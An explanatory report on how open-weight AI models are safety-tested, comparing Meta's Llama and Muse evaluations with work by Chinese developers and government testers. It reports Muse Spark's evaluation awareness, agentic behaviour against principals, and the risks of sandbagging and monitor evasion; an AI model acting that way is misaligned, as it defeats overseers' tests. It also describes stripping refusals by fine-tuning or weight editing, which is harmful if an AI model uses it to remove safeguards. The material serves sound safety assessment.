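# How open-weight AI releases are assessed: Meta, Chinese developers and government testers compared

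## What does assessing an open-weight release involve?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are numbers that store much of what the model has learned. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm adjusts during training until the system can predict text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on private servers and let customers use the models through an app or a programming interface (API) without getting a copy.

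An "open-weight" release is less open than an "open source" one. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, and some attach licence conditions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, gives Meta's Llama models as an example of both practices. Assessors can therefore run almost any test on the finished model, but they usually can't see its training data.

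The main families and their developers are:

- Llama and part of the Muse family, from Meta (United States)
- gpt-oss, from OpenAI (United States)
- DeepSeek, from the company of the same name (China)
- Qwen, from Alibaba (China)
- Kimi, from Moonshot AI (China)
- GLM, from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI (China)

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that open-weight models trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months on common benchmarks, depending on the ability. Dangerous abilities that appear in a closed model, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, may therefore soon appear in one that anybody can download.

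### What changes when the weights are public

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update had made the hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but a motivated person can look for another copy elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

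Many safeguards also stay with the developer when it releases a model's weights. Developers of hosted models use several layers of defence so that one may catch what another misses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update*, describe a layer in training, another at deployment and a third that monitors use afterwards. Model-level safeguards are protective behaviours trained into the weights, above all refusing harmful requests, and they remain when the model is downloaded. System-level safeguards are the input and output filters, classifiers that detect dangerous topics, monitoring and account bans that surround a hosted model. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that all of these require control over access. A developer can publish a filter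 alongside the weights, and UK AISI credits such filters with some value against accidents and unskilled misuse in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, but whoever runs the model can switch them off.

The user can also change the remaining safeguard, which is built into the model itself. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples, which alters its weights and so its behaviour. Companies fine-tune models to handle legal drafting or a minority language, but the same process can remove refusals. Bengio and colleagues find that open-weight models help research and innovation, but that their safeguards are easier to remove, and their use harder to monitor, than those of closed models. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless data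 sometimes weakens refusals by accident, a risk that *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists alongside deliberate misuse. Some companies sell fine-tuning of closed models through an API, and researchers have weakened refusals that way too, but the provider can inspect the training data and close the account.

Among model-level safeguards, refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge it still has, whereas filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge. In joint research with the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI found filtering more than ten times as effective at resisting hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training. But a model without the knowledge may still use a textbook that a user supplies, so an assessor also has to consider the tools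 and documents a user could provide.

### Ability and willingness

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it attempts a task, such as writing an exploit or answering virology questions. A safeguard evaluation tests how often it refuses or withholds harmful help. Good results on one are no evidence about the other. For example, a model whose weights contain extensive knowledge of dangerous pathogens would get a perfect score on a safeguard evaluation if it refused every request on the subject. If someone then fine-tuned the refusals away, that knowledge would be available on request.

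Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, turned this into arithmetic. Their estimate of a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" is a product:

effective dangerous capability ≈ accuracy on dangerous subjects × rate of compliance with harmful requests

In an invented example, a small model has an accuracy of 40%, a large one has 80%, and both comply with 5% of harmful requests. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives 0.02 and 0.04, so both models look safe. If someone removes the refusals so that both comply 95% of the time, the products rise to 0.38 and 0.76. The increase, called the "safety gap", is 0.36 for the small model and 0.72 for the large one. Dombrowski and colleagues measured this gap in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that it widened with model size. A developer that tests only the version with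 refusals may therefore miss most of the increase in danger from one generation to the next.

Dombrowski and colleagues measured accuracy and compliance separately. For accuracy, they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. For compliance, they used 1,111 open-ended harmful requests. The result is a rough proxy, because choosing the right answer out of four is much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work, and a model that guesses at random already gets a quarter of the questions right. The researchers knew of no benchmark that measures how well a model can help with actual harmful tasks, and thought that publishing one could itself be a security risk.

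### Four conditions for a test

The same questions can produce very different results depending on which version of the model is tested and how hard the tester tries to elicit answers. Four test conditions cover most published work.

| Condition | What the tester runs | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| As-released test | The published weights, with ordinary requests | How the model treats a user who makes no effort to get round its refusals | Everything that takes effort |
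| Jailbreak test | The published weights, with prompts written to defeat refusals | Whether particular tricks of wording work | Prompts nobody tried, and any change to the weights |
| Refusal-removed test | A version whose refusals someone has stripped out, by fine-tuning or by editing the weights (also called abliteration) | What the model already knows and can do once it cooperates | Abilities that further training could add |
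| Malicious fine-tuning test | A version trained on purpose to be more capable in a dangerous field | An estimate of the worst case | What a team with better data, more skill or more computing power would reach |

If a model gives harmful answers when tested as released, the result is hard to dismiss because no attack was needed, but a lack of harmful answers in that test offers little reassurance about an open-weight model. Jailbreak success rates depend heavily on the tester's ingenuity and patience, so two laboratories can report quite different rates for the same weights.

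Removing a model's refusals before testing it can damage the model, so a low capability score may reflect that damage rather than a lack of knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore also check the quality of answers to harmless questions before and after the removal, and they found that fine-tuning lowered it more than editing the weights did. Malicious fine-tuning goes further than removing refusals, because it also makes the model more skilled. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, in which they trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

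Capability evaluations make sense under all four conditions, but once a model's refusals have been removed, safeguard evaluations can measure only how much time, data and money it took to remove them.

### Why prompts give only a lower bound

A tester can try only some of the things a determined person could do with the weights. The worst result the tester finds may match the worst possible result or fall far short of it, and the tester can't tell which from those tests alone. As-released and jailbreak tests use only prompts, which leaves two gaps that Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. First, nobody can search all possible prompts, because there are vastly more strings of just 20 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) than particles in the known universe. Second, someone who has the weights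 can do more than prompt the model, so testing more prompts narrows only the first gap.

In their own experiment, they applied eight methods meant to make a small Llama 3 model "unlearn" hazardous biology. Before this, the model answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions on the subject correctly. The method with the best overall score brought accuracy down to 26%, about the level of guessing. The most effective of five prompt-based attacks raised it only to 28%, so a tester using prompts alone would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The most effective of six attacks that altered the model's weights or internal states raised it to 66%.

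Tests of altered versions do not strictly give an upper bound, although Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering provides "tighter upper bounds". Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks generally did better than prompt attacks they had held back for comparison, so a fine-tuning result can serve as a cautious estimate of what prompts would achieve. For a better-equipped team that also fine-tunes, the result is another lower bound, though a far higher and more useful one. Capability evaluations in general also give lower bounds. UK AISI acknowledges that its cyber tests of open-weight models probably understate their maximum ability slightly, since it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

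Tse and colleagues conclude that assessors should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced user could extract from it. Their framework, which Z.ai, the publisher of the GLM models, co-wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, divides potential users into four groups, from ordinary users to well-resourced organisations. Serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes considerable skill and computing power, so few people may be able to alter them. But a professional team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result, which ordinary users then need only download.

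A worst case describes what the model can do, but harm also depends on what else is available. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond existing models and other technologies. If an altered open-weight model can do only what a search engine or an older download already offers, its release adds little risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that marginal risk is hard to estimate in practice and that small increases can add up to a large one. Uplift studies get closer to actual harm by comparing people who do a task with a model's help to people who do it without. The method is still being developed. In November 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, to public comment. "SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for AI.

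### Who tests, and with what access

Developers have the most access, including to the training data, the intermediate versions and the model before its refusal training. They can run all four kinds of test while they can still withhold the weights, but they also have a product to launch. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues observed that developers of leading open-weight models typically tested only the finished, safety-trained version before release.

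The US government's tester is a centre within NIST that published its assessments of open-weight models as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its access to models depends on the developer. Under voluntary agreements, American companies give it models before release, frequently with safeguards reduced or removed, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It evaluated Chinese models such as Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 after their developers had publicly released the weights.

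The centre's position is not neutral. Its remit includes measuring risks, but also assessing the systems of "adversary" countries and ensuring US dominance of international standards. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials would transfer to the White House. This does not make the centre's measurements wrong, but it is a reason to look for published methods and a second tester.

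UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute as a government organisation for AI safety and security research founded in 2023. The institute has waited for the weights of Chinese open-weight models to be published before testing them. In the summer of 2026, for example, it planned to test Moonshot's Kimi K3 once the weights were out. It did not use the developers' own hosting services for its cyber tests of open-weight models, so any filters on those services did not affect the results.

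Outside researchers at universities, non-profits and security companies can alter an open-weight model themselves without asking anyone, which they cannot do with a closed model. Computing power often limits them. The toolkit of Dombrowski and colleagues can remove safeguards from models of up to roughly 300 billion parameters on a single eight-processor machine, but some open-weight models are larger. Researchers who cannot run a model themselves may use a hosted interface, where the host's filters can block requests that the model alone would answer. A low rate of harmful answers on the developer's own website may therefore be weak evidence of how the downloaded model behaves.

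## What did Meta test before it released the Llama models?

Meta tested each Llama generation from 2023 to 2025 with ordinary requests and with prompts written to defeat refusals. The only test it reported of a dangerous ability in a version without refusal training was a phishing simulation for Llama 3.1. It did not report any test in which it trained a model to be as dangerous as possible. The Llama 3.1 papers give the most detail. For Llama 4, Meta described its safety tests but published no figures.

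| Release | As-released test | Jailbreak test | Refusal-removed test | Malicious fine-tuning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | Yes | Yes | None for dangerous abilities | None reported |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Yes | Yes | Phishing only, on a version without safety training | None reported |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Yes, without figures | Yes, without figures | None reported | None reported |

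### Llama 2 (2023)

Meta published Llama 2 as a base model, trained only to predict text, and as Llama 2-Chat, which it had fine-tuned to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. Most of the safety testing in Meta's paper, *Llama 2* (2023), concerns the chat version. More than 350 people, including employees, contract workers and outside vendors, looked for prompts that drew harmful answers, a practice known as red teaming. On the version with 7 billion parameters, testers at first found an average of 1.8 such prompts per person per hour. After several rounds of testing and retraining, the rate fell to 0.45. Meta also had three raters judge each answer to roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts.

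Some of the red teaming addressed nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Meta's only published result from this work is that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". It gave no scores and did not describe the tasks, so a reader cannot tell what the models could do before the mitigation. Meta also mentions tuning the models to avoid topics such as bioterrorism and cybercrime, a safeguard that further fine-tuning can undo.

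Meta tested the base models only for truthfulness, toxicity and bias. On the toxicity test, the base model with 70 billion parameters produced toxic text in about 25% of cases, and the chat version did so in 0.01%. The difference came from fine-tuning, and anyone could download the base version, which had not been fine-tuned, from Meta. Meta had deliberately left much of the toxic text in the training data, partly because it helps a model learn tasks such as detecting hate speech. Meta advised developers to add safeguards before deploying a base model.

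In 2023, Meta defended the release mainly by pointing to its benefits. It argued that openness lets more people examine and improve the technology, and that small businesses could build on models they could not afford to train. A year later, it also argued that the models added little to what an attacker could already do.

### Refusal and hacking tests for Llama 3.1 (2024)

Meta tested Llama 3.1 with more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Some prompts were harmful requests, either plain or worded as jailbreaks, and others were harmless requests that looked suspicious. Meta compared the results with those of competing systems but did not name the competitors, because nobody outside the company could reproduce the numbers without its internal prompts.

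Meta ran these tests on the 405B model alone and together with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens requests and answers. In English, adding Llama Guard 3 cut harmful answers by 86% and roughly doubled refusals of harmless requests. Anyone who downloads the model can leave Llama Guard 3 out, so only the results for the model alone are relevant to deliberate misuse.

Meta's red team attacked the models through prompts, an approach it considered closer to likely real-world attacks. Several attacks worked on successive training versions, particularly when combined. Meta acknowledged that users might find new jailbreaks. It did not report any attempt by the red team to alter the weights.

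Meta gave hacking more attention than any other danger. Its companion paper *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested the Llama 3 models for eight kinds of cybersecurity risk and published the code for all the automated tests. Outsiders can run those tests on the same weights, which makes this the easiest part of Meta's work to check.

In the phishing test, a language model simulated a victim with an invented job, interests and background. The model under test tried to persuade the victim to do something unsafe, such as installing malware. Each model had 250 conversations, which another model scored. Four people also rated a sample of ten conversations per model without knowing which model had produced them. On a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), they gave Llama 3.1 405B an average of 2.62 and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo 2.90. The automated scores also put Alibaba's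 Qwen 2 72B above the Llama models.

Wan and colleagues inferred that Llama was unlikely to pose a greater phishing risk than models already available. The comparison with Qwen supports this better than the one with GPT-4 Turbo, because OpenAI can monitor and block GPT-4 Turbo users. The researchers acknowledge that real people may react differently from simulated victims.

This test used "helpful-only" versions of Llama 3, which lacked the usual safety training, so that refusals would not hide the models' ability. It therefore measured the same thing as a test of a model whose refusals have been removed. Meta therefore had such versions before the release and gave a reason for using them.

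In the simulated ransomware attack, Llama 3 70B and 405B worked more independently, issuing their own commands from one virtual machine to try to break into another that had known vulnerabilities. They were good at finding open ports and network services and sometimes identified a vulnerability, but every attempt to exploit one failed, so they never gained access to the target. Wan and colleagues counted 85 runs, whereas *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 20 for the 70B model and 23 for the 405B model, without explaining the difference.

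Wan and colleagues wrote that the ransomware test did not cover fine-tuning, better tools or more elaborate agent software, and that users who invested in these "may be more successful in developing autonomous cyber attack agents". They still rated the risk of successful autonomous attacks as low because the tested models had done so poorly. To reduce the risk further, they advised cloud providers to install Llama Guard 3.

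Llama 3.1 405B scored higher than any other model tested on a separate set of small practice programs with security flaws, averaging 0.49 against 0.40 for GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers did not consider this a breakthrough, because real programs are far larger and more complicated.

### The two uplift studies

Meta also tested whether Llama gave uplift to people planning or carrying out attacks. It defined uplift as the additional risk from a new technology compared with existing ones, such as web search.

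| | Cyberattack | Chemical and biological attack planning |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 Meta employees: 31 experts in offensive security and 31 novices with technical backgrounds | Teams of two, with either no formal training or some training and practical experience; Meta did not publish the number of teams |
| Comparison | The same people, first with the internet alone, then with the internet and Llama 3.1 405B | Separate teams, with the internet alone or with the internet and a Llama 3 model (70B or 405B) |
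| Extra tools for the model | A chat interface | Web search, hundreds of scientific papers and code execution |
| Task | Break into practice targets on Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service | Write a plan for a fictitious attack, from acquiring materials to delivery |
| Time | One hour per stage | Six hours |
| Result | Novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and took 9 minutes 12 seconds less per phase; experts completed 6% fewer and took 1 minute 44 seconds less. The differences were not statistically significant | No significant uplift overall, for either model size or for either type of weapon; Meta did not publish the scores |
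| Statistical power | Enough to detect only large effects | Meta reported that the sample was sufficient, but not what size of effect it could detect |

As a rough guide, a before-and-after comparison of 31 people has about an 80% chance (its statistical power) of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation at the usual threshold of significance, and it is more likely to miss smaller differences. The novices' 22% improvement could therefore be due to chance or reflect real help that the study was too small to confirm. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent". No novice completed every phase of an attack, with or without Llama.

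The result is harder to interpret because everybody used the model in the second stage, so what they learned in the first hour could have made Llama look more helpful than it was. Giving half the volunteers the model first would have helped separate its effect from that of practice. Other problems could have made Llama look less helpful than it was. Some volunteers were short of time because the second stage overlapped with scheduled meetings, and some hesitated to interrupt the model's answers because they wanted observers to have the complete text.

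Meta used separate teams in the chemical and biological study to avoid the practice problem. Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored each plan for scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and probability of success. Meta then used a Delphi process, in which experts revise their judgements over several rounds, to reduce differences between the scorers. After reviewing the results and consulting specialists, Meta judged there was a "low risk" that releasing the models would increase the danger of biological or chemical attacks.

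Without the number of teams, the scores or a margin of error, a reader cannot check how strongly the data support that judgement. "No significant uplift" could mean that the two groups' plans were almost equally good, or that the plans varied so much that even a sizeable improvement went undetected. The study also could not measure whether Llama would help someone carry out a difficult procedure, because the participants wrote plans and did no laboratory work.

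Meta did not specify for either study whether participants used the ordinary, safety-trained Llama or a helpful-only version. If they used the ordinary one, refusals may account for part of the low uplift, and someone who downloads the model could remove those refusals.

### The Frontier AI Framework (February 2025)

Meta had no published thresholds for withholding a model when it released Llama 3.1, though it had promised to set some at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, published in February 2025, presented the company's Frontier AI Framework as the fulfilment of that promise. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release but objected, in its response *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, that the framework covered only misuse. The framework's 2026 successor, Meta's *Advanced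 AI Scaling Framework*, also covers loss of control over AI systems.

In version 1.1 of the 2025 framework, Meta (2025) starts from catastrophic outcomes in two fields: cybersecurity, and chemical and biological weapons. It then describes "threat scenarios" that could lead to them. In one, an attacker uses AI to break into a fully patched company network without human help. In another, a small group with little or moderate skill learns enough to produce a known biological or chemical weapon. Meta assigns each model to one of three levels:

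- **Moderate:** the model would not give significant uplift towards a threat scenario. Meta can release it.
- **High:** the model gives significant uplift but does not enable anyone to carry out a whole scenario. Meta does not release it, and works to bring the risk down to moderate.
- **Critical:** the model would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Meta stops development and restricts access to a small number of experts.

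A model "uniquely enables" a scenario if the scenario would not happen without that particular model. Under a literal reading, a model could escape the critical level because a competitor's model was equally dangerous. No numerical threshold separates the moderate and high levels. Meta argued that the science of evaluation could not yet measure uplift definitively, and left the final assessment to senior decision-makers.

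The framework did not explicitly require tests of models that had been fine-tuned or had their refusals removed. Meta committed to considering how users might enhance a model's capabilities, and to testing the model with the "tools and scaffolding" that an attacker might use. Scaffolding is software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks without changing its weights. Meta also promised to check whether risks would stay within the thresholds under the planned form of release. That promise, if applied strictly to an open-weight model, would require tests of altered versions.

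Meta's ways of reducing risk include fine-tuning, misuse filters and staged release. The text also does not rule out Meta training a high-risk model to refuse, reclassifying it as moderate risk, and then publishing weights from which others could remove the refusals. Meta described jailbreak tests of its safeguards only for models it was not considering for external release. One could defend this on the ground that refusals offer little protection once the weights are public, but then the release decision would have to depend on what the model can do without them.

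### Llama 4 (April 2025)

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick two months later, on 5 April 2025, again with base versions. The model card, Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E*, identifies three "critical risk areas":

- **Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials:** Meta used "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to assess whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help malicious actors plan or carry out attacks. It also did red teaming for violations of its content policies. It stated no result or conclusion. The description of the evaluations mentions only chemical and biological weapons, although the heading covers all five.
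- **Child safety:** Meta filtered the training data, and experts assessed whether the trained model could produce harmful output. Meta used their findings for more fine-tuning and red teaming, and extended its tests to several images and languages. It did not publish what the experts found.
- **Cyberattack:** Meta worked out which abilities a catastrophic attack would require and tested Llama 4 and comparable models for them. The challenges covered automated attacks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and automating harmful workflows. Meta concluded that Llama 4 models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes".

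The card contains dozens of scores for subjects such as mathematics, coding and reading charts, but none for these three areas. Meta also did not state in the card which level of the Frontier AI Framework the models had reached, though their release implies "moderate". Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models graded the company's disclosures in December 2025. Its *Meta Transparency Report* gives Meta one point for naming the risks it considered and another for publishing thresholds. It gives zero for risk results, for code and prompts that would let others reproduce them, for naming outside evaluators who tested the model before release, and for evidence that its safeguards worked.

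Meta described some jailbreak testing. Its red team used adversarial prompts, and Meta introduced an automated system called Generative Offensive Agent Testing. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of Meta's public material, this system simulates attackers of medium skill in conversations of several turns. Some of Meta's other tests ran Llama 4 together with Llama Guard 3, so their results would apply to the filtered system rather than the weights alone.

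Meta left much of the remaining work to the developers who build on Llama. It says they are "in the driver seat" on safety and should run tests suited to their own applications before deploying them. The card for the chat version, Meta's *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E-Instruct* (2025), also makes them responsible for safe use in languages beyond the 12 that Meta supports, and for extra testing if they use more than five images at a time. This makes sense for a company building a medical chatbot, for example, because Meta cannot foresee every product. But it does not help with a user who wants the model to be dangerous, and the developer of one application cannot control copies that other people download.

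### Does low uplift justify publishing the weights?

Meta argued that releasing Llama 3.1 would add little risk because people with the model did not do significantly better than people with web search. Comparing the two groups is a reasonable way to estimate marginal risk. The ransomware test also supported Meta's conclusion, since the models never got into the target. Meta may well have been right that Llama 3.1 posed little danger of this kind in 2024.

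However, the studies measured how much a fixed model helped people over a few hours, while an attacker with the weights can work for months and change the model. The participants could not train Llama on examples of successful exploits or laboratory procedures, which might have given it skills it lacked at release. A developer has to try such training to estimate how much it adds, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025 before publishing the weights. Outside researchers have since altered Llama models, but too late to affect Meta's decision to release them.

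The size of the largest model offers some protection. Llama 3.1 405B needs 16 high-end processors across two machines to run at full precision, and few of the low-skill actors in Meta's study could manage that. But the 70B model needs much less hardware, and these actors could also use a version that someone else had altered.

Meta initially used web search as the baseline, but its 2025 framework defines uplift studies by comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". Each release can therefore raise the baseline for the next. If five successive models each improved an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the model before, Meta could judge each increase too small to matter even though the attacker's chance would end up 61% higher than at the start.

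## What did Meta test for its Muse models, closed and open?

In 2026 Meta began publishing long safety reports, first for models whose weights it kept private. It judged that Muse Spark, without safeguards, probably reached Meta's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons, and that Muse Spark 1.1 might also reach it for cyberattacks. It rated both models "moderate or lower" with the safeguards used on its hosted services. Meta released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, in August and of Muse Spark 1.2 in October.

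Meta tested a version of Muse Spark 1.1 that had no refusal training. Its model card for Muse Glimmer and its announcement of the Muse Spark 1.2 weights do not describe any test with refusals removed or any test of malicious fine-tuning.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Access | Safety results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed | Report of more than 150 pages, dated 28 April |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | Report of more than 100 pages, dated the same day |
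| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open-weight | Model card with chemistry and biology scores |
| 15 October | Muse Spark 1.2, under the name Muse Spark Open | Open-weight; closed since 5 August | Model card, with a full report to follow |

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented the model as the first in a new family. Fortune (2026) pointed out that few people could use it outside Meta's own products, whereas anyone could download and modify the company's earlier models. Meta published the safety report 20 days after the launch. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* states that the company ran only a "targeted subset" of the tests on a version that reasons for longer, and carried over the existing safeguards.

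### The Advanced AI Scaling Framework

Meta assessed the Muse models under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, the successor to its 2025 Frontier AI Framework. The new framework defines catastrophic outcomes in three domains: cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* lists two main dangers under loss of control. A model might make Meta's pre-release tests unreliable, for example by doing badly on purpose, or it might evade the automated systems that monitor it.

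Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) sets the "high risk" threshold at the point where a model's capabilities could "substantially contribute" to any threat scenario associated with a catastrophic outcome. Meta first judges the model without safeguards. If it can't rule out high risk, it has to add safeguards, check that they work and then judge the remaining risk. It releases the model only if that risk is "moderate or lower".

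The final rating therefore applies to a particular way of offering the model. Meta's conclusion about Muse Spark covered its use in the Meta AI assistant. Meta did a new assessment for version 1.1 partly because it was adding an API that would let outside developers connect the model to their own tools and software. It treated the API as a "conservative upper bound" on the added risk from all its products, since the API gave users the most freedom. Anyone who has the weights can do even more, including retrain the model, so this upper bound does not cover an open-weight release.

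Meta tested up to three configurations of Muse Spark 1.1:

- **Muse Spark 1.1:** the finished model, with its refusal training but without system-level safeguards. Meta calls this "unmitigated", which is confusing, because refusal training is itself a safeguard.
- **Muse Spark 1.1 System:** the same model with the safeguards of the API and Meta AI around it.
- **Muse Spark 1.1 Helpful:** a variant that never had refusal training. Meta used it for capability tests that the finished model might refuse.

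Testing the Helpful variant amounts to testing the model with its refusals removed, without the damage that removing them can cause. Meta describes it as an upper-bound baseline. That description is too strong for an open-weight model, because a user could train the model further in a dangerous field, and Meta's tests did not include a version trained that way.

### Chemical and biological results

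Meta tested scientific knowledge and the ability to troubleshoot laboratory work and use scientific software. It left refused questions out of the Muse Spark 1.1 scores rather than counting them as wrong answers. It later ran six of the same benchmarks on Muse Glimmer and, for context, on Moonshot's much larger open-weight model Kimi K3. Those results are in Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card for a compressed version of Glimmer.

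| Benchmark (% score) | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT (molecular biology) | 41.5 | 54.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| HPCT (human pathogens) | 52.3 | 55.7 | 61.9 | 59.6 |
| VCT (virology) | 37.0 | 49.7 | 52.0 | 48.0 |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2 | 85.6 | 87.0 | 84.2 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 80.2 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 81.9 |

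Kimi K3 scored higher than the first Muse Spark on three of the six benchmarks and lower on the other three. So by Meta's measurements, another company's open-weight model had roughly the same scientific knowledge as a model that Meta considered likely to be high risk without safeguards. This supports an argument that publishing Muse Spark's weights would add little risk, but it is also a reason to worry about Kimi K3.

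These benchmarks test knowledge that is useful in ordinary research too. For Muse Spark, Meta added tests on "bottlenecks", the obstacles that would otherwise stop or limit a real attacker. It compared the model with three open models that it labelled only A, B and C. Muse Spark scored 66.7% on chemical threats, against 53.3% for model A and zero for the other two. On biological threats it scored 50.0%, behind model A's 56.3%. Muse Spark and model A both scored 92.0% on carrying out an operation. The comparison is hard to use because Meta didn't name model A, so a reader can't tell whether it was widely downloaded or a model that few people could run.

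Meta concluded that it could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would contribute materially to its threat scenarios. It kept the high-risk rating for version 1.1, which scored higher on some tests. The average score with biological design tools, for example, rose from 39.2% to 55.2%. However, Meta had reported 46.2% for the older model in April on a measure with the same name, so a change in the test may explain part of the increase.

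### Hacking and loss of control

The cybersecurity rating changed between the two versions. In April Meta rated the risk from Muse Spark "moderate or lower", mainly because its hacking abilities fell well short of what the threat scenarios required. In July it could no longer rule out high risk for Muse Spark 1.1 without safeguards. Two other companies' models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, give a sense of scale:

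| Benchmark (% solved at the first attempt) | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 65.4 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| CyberGym (known flaws in real software) | 43.5 | 59.0 | 81.8 | 78.8 |
| ExploitGym (writing exploits) | not given | 0.8 | 14.8 | not given |
| CyScenarioBench (long attack scenarios) | 0.0 | 0.5 | 26.0 | 16.6 |

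Muse Spark 1.1 was good at puzzles but almost always failed the two tasks closest to a real attack, so the "high" rating looks like caution about an ability that was growing quickly. Meta's wording varied. In the opening summary, Meta wrote that it could not rule out high risk in either the chemical and biological domain or cybersecurity. In the governance section, it wrote that the model "reaches" the threshold for chemical and biological risks and that Meta could not rule this out for cybersecurity.

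Meta also had Muse Spark try to manipulate people in a simulation, and compared it with open models because the closed ones refused too often. Muse Spark scored 57.3. An open model again came close, with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 54.0, while Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 47.2 and DeepSeek V3 scored 41.2.

Meta rated loss of control "moderate or lower" for both versions, before and after safeguards. The first Muse Spark struggled to pursue a hidden goal without doing noticeably worse at its main task. However, Apollo Research, an outside company that tests AI models for deception, found that Muse Spark showed awareness of being evaluated more often than any model Apollo had tested before. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Meta followed this up and found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities or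 affected the decision to launch. Meta acknowledged that behavioural tests alone could not rule out a model clever enough to make the whole evaluation look credible.

This rating depends on the model's tendencies as well as its abilities, and training can change tendencies greatly. On a test of whether an AI agent acts against the people it works for, the rate of bad behaviour fell from 47.7% in Muse Spark to 1.1% in Muse Spark 1.1. Anyone who downloads a model could train it to behave badly more often.

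### Safeguards in the weights and around the service

Meta withheld its full list of safeguards so as not to weaken them. The ones it did describe divide as follows:

| Safeguard | Where it works | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse dangerous requests | In the weights | Remains until someone removes it |
| System-level safeguards on the API and Meta AI | Hosted service | Absent, unless the user adds their own |
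| Detecting and deterring persistent malicious use | Hosted service | Absent |
| Monitoring users' activity over long periods | Hosted service | Absent |
| Release to a small group of outside users first | Meta's control of access | Cannot limit who has copies |
| Protecting the weights from theft and tampering | Meta's own security | No longer relevant |

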